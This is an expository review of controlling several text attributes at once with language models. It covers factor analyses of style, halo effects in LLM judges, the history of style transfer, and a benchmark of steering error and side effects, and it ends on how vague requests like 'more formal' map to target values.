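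Biber's first dimension runs from conversation, which has many pronouns, contractions and present-tense verbs, to dense informational writing, which has many nouns, prepositions, adjectives and long words, and a varied vocabulary. The benchmark's scores for formality, reading difficulty and lexical diversity all use some of these features, so across English as a whole, the three scores partly measure the same difference.

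Neither study establishes that there are exactly six attributes. In 2011, Arthur Graesser and colleagues ran a similar analysis on school texts with Coh-Metrix, a program that also measures cohesion, the links between sentences. Their main components included two kinds of cohesion, along with narrativity, syntactic simplicity and word concreteness. None of Carroll's six resembles cohesion, and factor analysis can find only dimensions that its measures capture. If someone had counted jokes, there might be a humour dimension based on those counts.

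The names of the factors are also open to dispute. Biber names his in the chapter *Textual dimensions in speech and writing* (2012), where he says his interpretation assumes that features which occur together share a communicative function. Carroll asked whether some of his own factors reflected only the meanings of adjectives, in which case raters would have produced them without reading any prose. He answered that the ratings often correlated with his counts, which can only come from actual texts. This is a good answer for Personal Affect, but not for General Stylistic Evaluation, on which no count had a significant loading.

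### Why the data do not choose the axes

Even with the measures and the number of factors settled, the correlations leave the direction of the axes open. The invented table has a second solution that fits exactly as well:

| Measure | First solution, factor 1 | First solution, factor 2 | Second solution, factor 1 | Second solution, factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
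| Share of nouns | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Sentence length | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.71 | −0.42 |
| Clauses per sentence | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.64 | −0.49 |

For word length and share of nouns, the second solution gives a correlation of $0.71 \times 0.64 + 0.42 \times 0.49 \approx 0.66$, as before, and the other correlations are also unchanged. But its factors have a different meaning. All four measures load on the first factor, which looks like the overall heaviness of the prose. The second factor distinguishes heaviness that comes from the words from heaviness that comes from the sentences.

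The second solution is the first with its axes rotated by 45 degrees, and any other angle would fit equally well. Together the two factors explain 66.5% of the variance at any angle, but their individual shares change from 33% each in the first solution to 45% and 21% in the second. We therefore can't tell which factors are the real ones from how much variance each explains.

Analysts usually pick the rotation that gives the simplest pattern, with each measure loading strongly on few factors, as Carroll and Biber did. This makes the factors easier to name, but it is a preference about how to describe the data. A researcher who wanted a single scale of difficulty could reasonably prefer the second solution, whose first axis lies close to the Flesch-Kincaid grade.

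Machine-learning researchers hoped to get around this with more flexible methods. They wanted programs that could look at unlabelled data, such as pictures, and work out the separate factors behind it, such as an object's colour and position. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible in general. Their theorem starts with two or more hidden factors $z_1, \dots, z_d$ that are statistically independent and together generate the data. It says that there are infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ for which

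$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \ \text{ almost everywhere, for all } i \text{ and } j$$

while $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$. The inequality means that changing any one of the original factors changes all of the new ones, so the two sets are completely mixed up with each other. Yet both can generate exactly the same data. A program that sees only the data can't tell which set is behind it, and if it separates one set correctly, it must mix up the other.

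For example, suppose two independent factors both follow a bell curve. Plotted together, they form a round cloud that looks the same after a 45-degree turn. The theorem also covers clouds that would look different after a turn, such as a square one, by using a more complicated function than a rotation. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that the result holds even with an infinite amount of data.

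Locatello and colleagues then trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image data sets. Settings and random starting values seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick the good models without labels for the true factors.

The theorem covers arbitrary data, and real data may have structure that a well-chosen method can exploit. For example, the data do determine the axes when the factors are independent, combine by simple addition and don't follow bell curves. The attributes that users name probably don't meet these conditions, since formality and reading difficulty aren't independent in ordinary text. The theorem is therefore an objection to anyone who hopes a program can find a single correct set of attributes from a large collection of texts. It doesn't affect the work of Chang and colleagues, who chose their axes and never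 claimed to have discovered them.

### What counts as a side effect

The target depends on the choice of axes, because an attribute that the user doesn't mention keeps its old value, and the axes determine which attributes there are. Once the target is fixed, rotating the axes makes no difference, since it doesn't change the distance between two points.

In the worked example at the beginning, the user asked only for a harder text, but the model also made it more formal. A designer could replace the formality axis with "relative formality", the formality score minus the difficulty score, which measures how formal a text is for its level of difficulty. This loses no information, because adding the difficulty score back gives the original formality score.

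| | Axes: difficulty and formality | Axes: difficulty and relative formality |
|---|---|---|
| Source | (0.2, 0.3) | (0.2, 0.1) |
| Target | (0.6, 0.3) | (0.6, 0.1) |
| Output | (0.5, 0.6) | (0.5, 0.1) |
| Steering error | 0.316 | 0.1 |
| Miscalibration | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Orthogonality | 0.71 | 0 |

The side effect disappears on the new axes, even though the request and the resulting text are the same. Measured on these axes, the model made the text harder by three quarters of the requested amount and changed no other attribute.

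Relative formality is less contrived than it looks. Someone who wants a chatty introduction to physics made harder may well expect it to read more like a textbook, and would find it strange if it stayed as chatty. Chang and colleagues seem to recognise this tension, since one version of their prompt forbids any other change, "even if it makes the rewritten text sound unnatural or otherwise awkward". Holding formality fixed is clearly part of the request when the prompt includes that sentence, but otherwise it is only a result of how the designer defined the axes.

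The best reply is that users supply the axes in their requests. They ask for a text to be "more formal", not for more relative formality or a 45-degree mixture of two factors. If the space is meant to represent requests, the words people use in them are a better guide to its axes than any factor analysis.

This seems right for the attributes that a user names. It helps much less with the attributes that should stay the same, because a request for harder text doesn't list them, and a side effect is an unwanted change in one of them. Ordinary words also overlap. Of Carroll's 29 scales, 17 had high loadings on General Stylistic Evaluation, among them "graceful–awkward", "clear–hazy", "original–trite" and "vivid–pale". "Masculine–feminine" went with "earnest–flippant", which reflects the judges' associations more than the prose. Giving each of these words its own axis would therefore create many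 more axes than there are distinct qualities.

### Ratings that nearly coincide

Ratings on different scales may correlate highly because the attributes really do occur together, as they would if graceful passages tended to be clear. They may also correlate because judges who liked a passage rated it highly on every scale. Psychologists call this the halo effect, which Edward Thorndike described in 1920. Carroll's study shows a hint of it. He told the judges to rate content on four of the scales and style on the other 25, and concluded from the results that they had not kept the two apart.

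Essay scoring shows how hard it is to separate the explanations. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models score 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school exam on its five official criteria. Each model's scores on different criteria correlated at 0.48 to 0.79, and human scores for the same essays correlated at 0.64. These correlations alone don't show a halo effect, because a student who argues well probably also writes better sentences.

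To get closer to the halo effect, Sunkavalli predicted every score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the criterion, then correlated what was left over. The remaining correlation averaged 0.26 across the models. Whether this is worse than in people depends on the comparison. Set against trained raters who had scored other essays on other criteria, the models seemed to show at least as much halo. When models and people rated the same English essays on the same criteria, the result reversed:

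| English essays | Typical model judge | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

Sunkavalli rightly treats the question as unresolved. The same human raters had scored between 0.00 and 0.26 when analysed without the models. A measure that can change this much when the analysis includes other raters isn't yet a firm basis for ranking raters.

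The overlap looks greater in tests that compare chatbots. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) studied Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries. Four model judges compared answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and were told not to mix the criteria. For most pairs of criteria, the rank correlation was above 0.93. Feuer and colleagues conclude that supposedly distinct criteria "behave interchangeably".

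Part of this probably comes from the models being compared, which ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022 that struggles to write a coherent paragraph, to a version of GPT-4. When two models differ that much in ability, the stronger one wins on nearly every criterion. The wording of the criteria may also contribute, since the one for correctness also covers typos and whether the answer followed instructions on style.

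Even so, the five scores clearly contain much less information than five independent scores would. They also didn't fully explain the judges' overall verdicts, leaving 26% of the variation unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without its reasoning mode. These judges are old, and newer ones may do better.

Only conciseness stood apart from the other criteria. It did so again in *Deterministic vs. Probabilistic Summarisation* (2026), where Llama 3 judged summaries of computer code. Rankings on accuracy, adequacy and two other content criteria correlated with the aggregate ranking at between 0.88 and 0.92, but the conciseness ranking correlated at only 0.40. Conciseness is also the criterion closest to something a reader can count. Two studies aren't many, but they suggest that model judges separate a quality from others more easily when it is directly visible in the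 text.

A score may not track the human judgement it is named after. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that language models often conflate criteria such as fluency and relevance. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), a model judge's "correctness" score correlated at 0.90 with people's ratings of coherence, while its "coherence" score correlated at only 0.36. The 0.90 correlation was barely statistically significant, so the sample must have been tiny, and the result is more an illustration than a finding.

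Halo would be especially harmful in an attribute space. Suppose a user asks for a more graceful text, the model delivers one without changing any facts, and the judge raises its score for correctness as well as for grace. The measurements would then show a side effect that exists only in the scoring. The usual precaution is to ask about one criterion at a time, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does so for this reason. When Sunkavalli tried this on six of the cheaper models, the typical leftover correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16. Feuer and colleagues found that it changed the scores a lot but hardly affected how the chatbots ranked. These results are compatible, since separate questions can reduce halo without changing the order of models that differ so widely in ability.

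A better test is to edit the text and see which scores change. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, did this for overclaiming in scientific writing, which earlier researchers had treated as a single quality. Some edits widened a claim's scope, for instance from one river basin to all basins, and others made the claim more certain, such as by deleting "may". People confirmed the direction of each change. All seven model judges detected wider scope more often than greater certainty, by an average of 12 percentage points. Telling a model to be accurate also moved scope and certainty in opposite directions. Sweeping claims and overconfident ones may well occur together in published papers, so a factor analysis could easily have merged them.

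## Changing one attribute while holding the rest fixed

A user might ask for a text to be made harder to read with nothing else changed. Researchers were looking for ways to make such edits before chatbots became common, in a field called style transfer, which tries to rewrite a text in a new style while keeping its content. A system might turn a rude message into a polite one, or a negative restaurant review into a positive one. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021), a survey of the field, lists three aims: the output should keep the content, have the new style and read naturally. A system can do well on two of these aims by neglecting the third. An exact copy of the source keeps the content and reads naturally but doesn't change the style, while "Best restaurant ever!" is natural and very positive but loses the content of the review.

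### Splitting style from content

Most early systems tried to separate style from content inside the model. An encoder turned a sentence into a list of numbers that was supposed to hold only the content, and a decoder wrote a new sentence from those numbers and a label for the new style. To remove the old style from the numbers, researchers trained a discriminator to predict the style from them, and trained the encoder to make those predictions fail. Once the discriminator did no better than chance, the numbers seemed to contain no information about style.

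Subramanian, Lample and colleagues (2018), in *Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer*, tested whether a system of this kind really removes style. They trained one to remove positive or negative sentiment, then trained a new classifier, with the same design as the discriminator, to detect sentiment in the encoder's output.

| Weight on removing sentiment | Discriminator's accuracy in training | New classifier's accuracy |
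|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.5% | 93.8% |
| 0.1 | 57.6% | 94.5% |
| 10 | 51.9% | 85.2% |

At the highest weight, the discriminator's accuracy was close to chance, but the new classifier still recovered the sentiment 85% of the time. The encoder had learned to fool that particular discriminator without discarding the sentiment information.

Subramanian and colleagues concluded that separating style from content was hard and unnecessary. Their system leaves the old style in the numbers that represent the text and trains the decoder to overwrite it. In training, the system rewrites a positive review as a negative one, then tries to turn the rewrite back into the original, which serves as the correct answer. *Text Style Transfer* (2020), a review of the field, describes several other systems that change style without separating it from content.

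The system still had to balance preserving content against changing style. When the encoder kept a separate set of numbers for every word, the decoder mostly replaced words one at a time. When the encoder merged the numbers for neighbouring words, the decoder changed the style more easily but lost more of the content. Subramanian and colleagues made the amount of merging adjustable so that a designer could choose the balance.

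Some of their own examples lose quite a lot of the original. A relaxed post about watching *Star Wars* by the Christmas tree became an annoyed post about watching *The Voice* at the computer. They define content as whatever in a text does not depend on the attributes. By that definition the Christmas tree may not be content, because relaxed people write about Christmas trees more than annoyed people do. An attribute learned from labelled examples can therefore end up including topics. The formulas that Chang and colleagues use avoid this problem because none of them measures topic.

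### Styles that usually occur together

Changing one style can also change another. Kang and Hovy (2019), in *Style is NOT a single variable*, call this "style drift". They trained a classifier on 15 styles, including formality, politeness, humour and sentiment, and ran it on a million tweets to measure which styles occurred together. They then had GPT-2, a small language model, write text in each combination of two styles, and asked people how well the text matched both styles.

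| Requested combination | Human rating (1 to 5) | Correlation in tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Positive and polite | 3.11 | 0.58 |
| Negative and impolite | 2.89 | 0.63 |
| Negative and polite | 2.52 | 0.17 |
| Positive and impolite | 2.45 | 0.21 |

The combinations that were rarer in tweets got lower ratings, which Kang and Hovy take as evidence that some styles naturally contradict each other. But the ratings show only that this system did worse on rare combinations. People often write text that is both negative and polite, such as rejection letters, and a fan who swears with delight is positive and arguably impolite. The system picks words by multiplying their likelihood in ordinary text, as estimated by GPT-2, by how well they fit each style, so it will tend to do poorly on combinations that ordinary text rarely contains. The classifiers also affected what the text was about. Kang and Hovy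 note that the politeness classifier, which was trained on a forum for programmers, made the generated text mention bugs and 3D.

In *StylePTB*, Lyu, Liang and colleagues (2021) studied combinations of much smaller edits. They defined 21 edits to short news sentences, such as putting a verb in the past tense, turning active into passive or removing a prepositional phrase, and paired some of them to make 32 combinations. They also tried to reproduce 50 informal-to-formal rewrites from an existing collection by hand, using these edits plus corrections to spelling and capitals, and succeeded with 72%. Two-thirds of those successes needed more than one edit. Making a sentence more formal therefore usually takes several changes, any of which may also affect its length or vocabulary.

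A model trained only on the single edits did badly when asked for two at once. It usually made only one of them, for instance changing the tense but not the voice. The table shows how much of the wording matched the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Past tense, and remove a phrase | Future tense, and make passive |
|---|---|---|
| One model trained on single edits | 0.54 | 0.42 |
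| Two single-edit models in sequence | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| One model trained on combinations | 0.77 | 0.50 |

These models also used GPT-2, and a current chatbot could almost certainly make both edits to a twelve-word sentence. The study is still a useful warning about method, because testing each edit separately would have missed the failure.

### Content is not one of the coordinates

Some edits in *StylePTB* replace a word with its rarest synonym, according to a dictionary. One of these edits changed a share "offering" to an "oblation", which is a religious sacrifice. The two words have the same number of syllables and are the same part of speech, so the substitution would not change measured reading difficulty or formality.

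Chang and colleagues checked separately for lost content, using the model judge described earlier to compare the source and the output. The judge's instructions were lenient, allowing the two texts to differ drastically in tone, length and wording as long as they "very broadly discuss the same topics and/or events". In the main results, Chang and colleagues rejected at most six of the 2,048 rewrites from any model. The judge flagged 41 rewrites by GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the human reviewer found 40 of those flags mistaken and reinstated the rewrites.

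So the models were not gaming the benchmark with unrelated text, but some rewrites changed or added details. In the Reddit post about a party, a woman will "probably" stay in Toronto to work, but in the trained model's more formal version she "intends" to find employment there. The slang version of the news story adds that the singer is "super famous now". Both rewrites would pass a check for the same broad topic, though the person who wrote the post might well object to "intends".

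A model can also preserve the content perfectly by returning the source text unchanged. In a test with two attributes, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from July 2024, did this for 135 of 1,024 requests, or 13.2%. An exact copy passes the content check and has an orthogonality of zero, so only miscalibration counts against it. A benchmark that measured only content preservation and side effects, and not progress towards the target, would give full marks to a model that always copied the source.

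### How close the models came

The main experiment used all 2,048 requests, each naming three of the four attributes. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. They include Qwen3, several versions of Llama 3 and GPT, and small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

The median steering error was 0.452 for Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024) and 0.429 for GPT-4.1 (April 2025), compared with 0.770 for picking a random level for every attribute. If an error of 0.452 were spread evenly over the four attributes, the text would be off by 2.3 school grades, 6.5 points of formality, 19 points of lexical diversity and 323 words.

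Random levels are a lenient baseline, since a user could also have kept the source text. Judging by how Chang and colleagues sampled the targets, returning the source unchanged would miss by about 0.7 on a typical request. The models did better than that, but perhaps only by a third.

Larger models were better at changing an attribute by the right amount. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for the 70B version. Chang and colleagues expect some miscalibration to remain, because a model can't infer which distances they meant by "slightly" and "much".

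Orthogonality improved far less. Llama 3.3 70B did best in its family, with a median of 0.718, which means that its typical move was 46 degrees off the requested direction. With four attributes, a move in a completely random direction has a median orthogonality of about 0.91, so the model was clearly responding to the request. With only two attributes, the random median is 0.71, and a score of 0.718 would be no better than chance.

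Chang and colleagues attribute most of the steering error to side effects. The four-attribute figure alone can't establish this, because it also includes error from making the requested changes in the wrong proportions. They have more direct evidence from requests that named reading difficulty but not formality. They plotted how Llama 3.3 70B moved each text on those two axes and found that requests for harder text tended to make it more formal too, a pattern they call a "current".

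They also compared requests that follow the usual pattern, such as harder and more formal, with requests that go against it, such as harder and less formal. Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.404 on the first kind and 0.535 on the second, and the largest GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models in the test also had higher error on the second kind. Llama's gap of 0.131 is substantial, but its median error was still 0.404 when requests followed the usual pattern, so the pattern explains only part of the error.

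### Better prompts and more attempts

Chang and colleagues tried ten versions of the prompt on Llama 3.1 8B. Some forbade any unrequested change, some asked the model to plan its edits first, and some added specific advice. The version that reduced miscalibration most omitted the prohibition and added advice, lowering the median from 0.667 to 0.444. No version improved orthogonality much.

One reason may be the advice itself, which Chang and colleagues took from the model's own plans for each text. One of the prompts they print asks for a text that is longer, more formal and less diverse in its language, without mentioning reading difficulty. The first piece of advice is to combine short sentences into longer, more complex ones. That raises the reading-difficulty score, so a model that follows its own plan will cause a side effect.

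Best-of-N sampling worked better. The model writes N rewrites of each text, and a program keeps the one with the lowest steering error. With four attempts, Llama 3.1 8B reached a median orthogonality of 0.673 and a median error of 0.404, which was lower than GPT-4.1's with a single attempt. Each further doubling of N lowered the error by at most 0.031, so after five doublings, at 128 attempts, the median error must still have been about 0.25 or more.

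This method also needs information that a model doesn't normally have, because the program uses the target's coordinates and the four formulas to pick the best rewrite. Best-of-N is therefore more useful as a way to find out what a model can write than as a product feature.

### Training on the error

If a model produces good rewrites but only rarely, training might make them more common. Chang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. They limited the attributes to reading difficulty and formality, and each training request asked for a change in one of the two. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 64 rewrites for each request, and the training used the eight with the lowest steering error and the eight with the highest. The table gives mean results on 1,024 requests about texts the model had not seen in training.

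| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one attempt | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Untrained, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained only to reduce miscalibration | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained only to reduce orthogonality | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Trained to reduce steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

With one attempt, the trained model came much closer to the target than the untrained model's best of 128. Orthogonality, which measures side effects, stayed about the same, but the untrained model's was low partly because it changed so little. Its miscalibration was almost 1, the same as for a copy of the source. The trained model stopped copying and changed the texts far more, with about the same share of that change falling outside the requested direction. Chang and colleagues report that the remaining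 side effects are most visible when the request is about formality and reading difficulty should stay fixed.

The training signal has to penalise both side effects and miscalibration. A model penalised only for side effects nearly eliminated them but ended up farther from the target than before training. A model penalised only for miscalibration learned to change the named attribute but let the other one drift.

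Chang and colleagues also tested requests to change both attributes, which the model had never seen in training. Before training, mean orthogonality was 0.216 for requests that followed the usual pattern and 0.330 for those that went against it. After training, the figures were 0.322 and 0.317. They interpret the closing of this gap as a sign that the model can control the attributes more independently. That may be right, but the gap closed mainly because results got worse for requests that followed the usual pattern, while results for the others barely changed.

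### Is the coupling in the language or in the model?

When a rewrite becomes both harder to read and more formal, there are three possible causes. English may have few ways to change one without the other. The formulas that score the two attributes may respond to the same edits. For example, replacing "she" with "the defendant" raises both scores. Or the model may tend to make the two changes together because they occur together in its training text.

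Chang and colleagues tried to isolate the model's contribution by analyzing the rewrites that Llama 3.1 8B produced in the best-of-128 experiment. They predicted each attribute of a rewrite from the source text's scores and the instructions, allowing for differences between sources. The residual is what remained after the prediction, the change that neither the source text nor the instructions account for. They then compared the correlations among the source texts' attributes with the correlations among the residuals.

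Several attributes rose together in the source texts, but many of the correlations changed sign in the residuals. The residuals should have shown the same pattern if the model had only reproduced it, so Chang and colleagues conclude that the model adds some coupling of its own.

Chang and colleagues call their analysis preliminary, which seems fair because it does not isolate the model's effect on the residuals. The source correlations compare different texts, while the residuals compare rewrites of the same text, so there is no strong reason to expect them to match even if a person did the rewriting. The scoring formulas could also make the residuals correlate, since one unrequested edit can change two scores. To isolate the model's effect, someone would have to give the same requests to human editors, score their rewrites with the same formulas and see whether the residuals differed.

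The training results are better evidence. Training cut the steering error by 60% on new texts without changing English or the formulas, so at least 60% of the error came from how the model wrote.

The Reddit post that was supposed to become more formal but easier to read is a good example because the untrained model also rewrote it.

| Version | Words per sentence | Syllables per word | Reading grade | Formality |
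|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 22.5 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 41.2 |
| Untrained model | 22.0 | 1.7 | 13.2 | 64.0 |
| Trained model | 12.5 | 1.4 | 5.8 | 53.7 |

The untrained model replaced short words with long ones ("the nocturnal excursion commenced") but kept the sentences the same length, so the reading grade more than doubled. The trained model offset its longer words with shorter sentences, which shows that the untrained model's seven-grade increase was avoidable. The grade comes from formulas, though, and readers may not find the trained model's version any easier than the source.

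### Which points can a rewrite reach?

A target is reachable if some text has the requested scores and keeps the source's meaning. One such text is enough to prove this, even if no model would normally write it. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the target is unreachable, because the model may have missed a text that works.

The Reddit rewrite proves that formality can rise by 12.5 points, or 0.44 on the benchmark's scale, without any rise in the reading grade. It doesn't quite prove that the requested target was reachable, because "easier to read" without a modifier means a change of at least 0.2 on that scale, about two grades, and the trained model lowered the grade by only 0.2. Chang and colleagues also chose this example because it showed the largest improvement in side effects, so it can't be used to estimate how often such rewrites succeed.

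Suppose a writer splits a long sentence by replacing "and" with a full stop. The reading grade falls because the sentences are shorter, but formality hardly changes because its formula ignores conjunctions. A writer can therefore adjust formality first and then use sentence length to correct the reading grade, at least until the sentences are too short to split or too long to follow.

Even if a writer can set any two attributes independently, they may not be able to set three. Consider the number of words in a text, the number of sentences and the average sentence length. A writer can choose any two of these freely, but those two determine the third. A text with 300 words and 20 sentences must average 15 words per sentence, so it can't average 10. Tests of every pair would find no problem, although most combinations of all three are impossible.

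The benchmark's four formulas have no exact link of this kind, but the content ties them together loosely, which matters most for length. A request can require a length change of up to 0.7, or about 1,000 words. An editor might have to cut a text from 1,223 words to 221, which is impossible without dropping most of the detail. A writer lengthening a text might have to add 1,000 words without adding anything new, and possibly make the vocabulary more varied too. The content check is lenient enough to let a model summarise or invent, so a model may be able to meet these targets under the benchmark's rules but not for a user who wants the same content.

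The benchmark keeps each coordinate between 0 and 1, which rules out extreme values of a single attribute but not impossible combinations of attributes. If the best of 128 attempts still misses a target, the target may be impossible to hit, or this small model may hit it only once in a thousand tries.

Lyu and colleagues had two people carry out each of their edits on 20 sentences. The people far outperformed the models on the hard edits, so those edits were clearly possible. Chang and colleagues report no such human baseline, so the four-attribute results don't separate the models' failures from edits that no writer could have made. Having a few skilled editors attempt the same edits, using a program that displayed the four scores as they typed, could show how much of the median error of 0.45 is due to the model.

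### Later work on several attributes

Some researchers have built the idea of a target point into the system that writes the text. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *C3TG*, let a user set a strength from 0 to 1 for attributes such as joy, humour and formality, out of 17 in all. Their system, which uses the 2023 model Llama 2, writes a draft and then revises it to lower a penalty:

$$E(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i \,\lvert C_i(x) - T_i \rvert + \sum_j \beta_j \,\lvert C_j(x) - C_j(x_{\text{prev}}) \rvert$$

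Here $C_i(x)$ is a classifier's score for attribute $i$ in the new draft, and $T_i$ is the target. The first sum is the remaining distance to the targets for the attributes the user asked for. The second penalizes changes to attributes that the current revision should leave alone, and the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each attribute matters. Li and colleagues report more accurate control than earlier systems. One weakness is that the formula compares each draft only with the previous one, $x_{\text{prev}}$, so an attribute could drift a little in every revision and end up far from where it started without ever incurring a large penalty.

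Other systems use activation steering, which changes the numbers inside the model while it writes. A researcher finds a direction in those numbers that is associated with a trait and shifts them along it. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) took the overlapping directions for two correlated traits, power and coordination, and adjusted them until they were at right angles. This made the coupling between the traits much weaker but did not remove it, and one of the methods gave different results depending on which trait it steered first. Directions can evidently be independent inside a model without having independent effects on the text.

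*ORBIT* (2026) had more success with helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. Its method made answers more concise and more coherent and left helpfulness about the same, while two methods that required training lowered both helpfulness and coherence. A model judge scored all three attributes, so a halo effect could explain some of the agreement between the helpfulness and coherence scores.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison, testing 23 methods on two sizes of Gemma 2, a model from 2024. For each method, the paper reports how strongly a requested concept appeared in the text and what else got worse, including fluency, mathematics, factual knowledge and resistance to harmful requests. Pushing harder generally produced more of the concept and more damage. No activation method expressed the concept more strongly than a well-written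 prompt without also doing more damage. A space of four text attributes would not show most of these side effects, since a model could keep the same formality and length and still get worse at mathematics.

Prompting also did better in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which varied how specific a request was. A general request might ask for more redundant language, a narrower one for each statement to be paraphrased immediately, and the narrowest for the text to contain "(i.e.,". Scores ran from 0 to 4 and combined success at the request with relevance and fluency. On Gemma 2 9B, one common activation method fell from 2.76 on general requests to 0.07 on the narrowest, while prompting stayed around 3.0. Xu and colleagues tested only one concept at a time, so their results don't show whether prompts can control several at once.

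In *The Illusion of Control*, Bing and Shao (2026) describe a failure to reach requested combinations of attributes. Their system writes restaurant reviews from a short internal code that is supposed to set four attributes: sentiment, the writer's gender, the type of cuisine and the tense. Classifiers inside the system read the attributes from the code. Bing and Shao adjusted the code until every classifier gave the requested value, but the resulting reviews matched the requested attributes only 41% to 47% of the time, when chance would give about 42.5%. Many of the reviews were repetitive loops or had nothing to do with restaurants.

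The adjusted codes were three to seven times farther from the codes of real reviews than working codes were. The classifiers accepted them, but the text generator had not been trained on anything like them. Bing and Shao got much better results by predicting the average code of real reviews with the requested attributes, which raised accuracy to between 55% and 76%, even for a combination absent from the training data. Their models were small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters in this test, but the adjusted codes are still a clear example of points that satisfy every measurement without corresponding to any sensible text.

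Reported successes in this area warrant some caution. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (Lorandi and Belz, 2026) re-tested 12 systems that control sentiment, topic or required words. It used the same data for every system and averaged the scores of three classifiers for sentiment and for topic, since a single classifier can favour a particular system. Most systems did worse than their developers had reported. These were older systems, the most capable being Llama 2 70B, but newer papers also tend to choose their own data and judge.

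The whole comparison relies on old models. The newest models that Chang and colleagues tested date from April 2025, and the Gemma, Llama and Qwen models in the two 2026 steering benchmarks date from 2024. Within Chang and colleagues' sample, newer models were better at changing attributes by the right amount but hardly better at avoiding side effects. That trend may not have continued. Current models can also work as agents, so a model could write a draft, run a program that computes the four scores, revise the draft and check again. Best-of-N sampling is a crude version of this that doesn't use the failed attempts to improve later ones, and it helped a small model considerably. An agent would probably get much closer to the target if it had the formulas and the coordinates, but a user who types "a bit more formal" supplies neither.

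## Turning vague and incomplete requests into coordinates

A request to make a text "more formal" specifies an axis and a direction along it, but not how far to move. If the text scores 0.3 on formality, rewrites at 0.31 and 0.95 are both more formal, but most people who made the request would probably be unhappy with either. The model has to supply a target value that the user didn't give.

### Adjectives without a fixed threshold

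Linguists call words such as "formal", "long" and "expensive" gradable adjectives, because things can have these qualities to different degrees. The textbook chapter *Fixing free parameters* describes the usual account, in which something is expensive if its price passes a threshold that depends on the context. A large part of that context is the comparison class, the set of things the speaker has in mind. An e-mail that is formal for a message to a friend would be casual for a letter to a court.

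Even when the comparison class is known, there are borderline cases that a reader would hesitate to call either formal or informal. Changing one "don't" to "do not" never seems to make an informal e-mail formal, but enough changes of that size will.

Some gradable adjectives avoid this problem because their scale has an end. A glass is full when it can hold no more, and a line is straight when it has no bend. Linguists call these adjectives absolute and ones like "formal" relative. A request for a text "free of spelling mistakes" therefore comes close to giving a coordinate, which is zero mistakes. A request that includes a number also comes close. The user in the chat logs who wanted a ninth-grade reading level was asking for 0.61 on the benchmark's scale. The same user also wanted "engaging language" and no change in meaning, neither of which has a coordinate there.

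Chang and colleagues treat formality, too, as if it had a minimum and a maximum. They don't ask for extreme texts to be made more extreme, since they hold that "a very informal message cannot be made even more informal". This is doubtful because "informal" is a relative adjective, and a text can score below the bottom of their scale.

### From a word to a distribution

A listener who is uncertain about the threshold can still make a good guess at it. *Fixing free parameters* describes a proposal by Lassiter and Goodman in which the listener works out the threshold and the score together by asking why the speaker used the word. If almost every e-mail counted as formal, calling one formal would tell the listener little, so hearing the word is evidence that the threshold is fairly high. But a very high threshold is less likely, because few e-mails would pass it.

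A small invented example shows how this works. Suppose work e-mails have one of five formality scores, in the proportions given further down, and that the threshold is equally likely to be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. The speaker can say "formal", if it is true, or say nothing. Let $G$ be the share of e-mails above the threshold. In this example the speaker says "formal" with probability

$$S = \frac{1}{1 + (G/0.3)^2}$$

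The 0.3 reflects how much effort the word takes, and the power of 2 reflects how reliably speakers choose the more useful option. Both values are arbitrary.

| Threshold | E-mails above it | Chance the speaker says "formal" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 90% | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 70% | 0.155 |
| 0.6 | 30% | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 10% | 0.90 |

To find how likely each score is after hearing "formal", the listener multiplies the share of e-mails with that score by the sum of the chances for every threshold below it. For a score of 0.7 this gives 0.2 × (0.10 + 0.155 + 0.50) = 0.151, and for 0.9 it gives 0.1 × 1.655 = 0.166. Dividing by the total over all scores, 0.439, gives probabilities of 34% and 38%. The table repeats the calculation for text messages, which are mostly informal.

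| Formality score | Work e-mails | E-mails called "formal" | Text messages | Messages called "formal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 5% | 30% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 23% | 20% | 39% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 34% | 10% | 44% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
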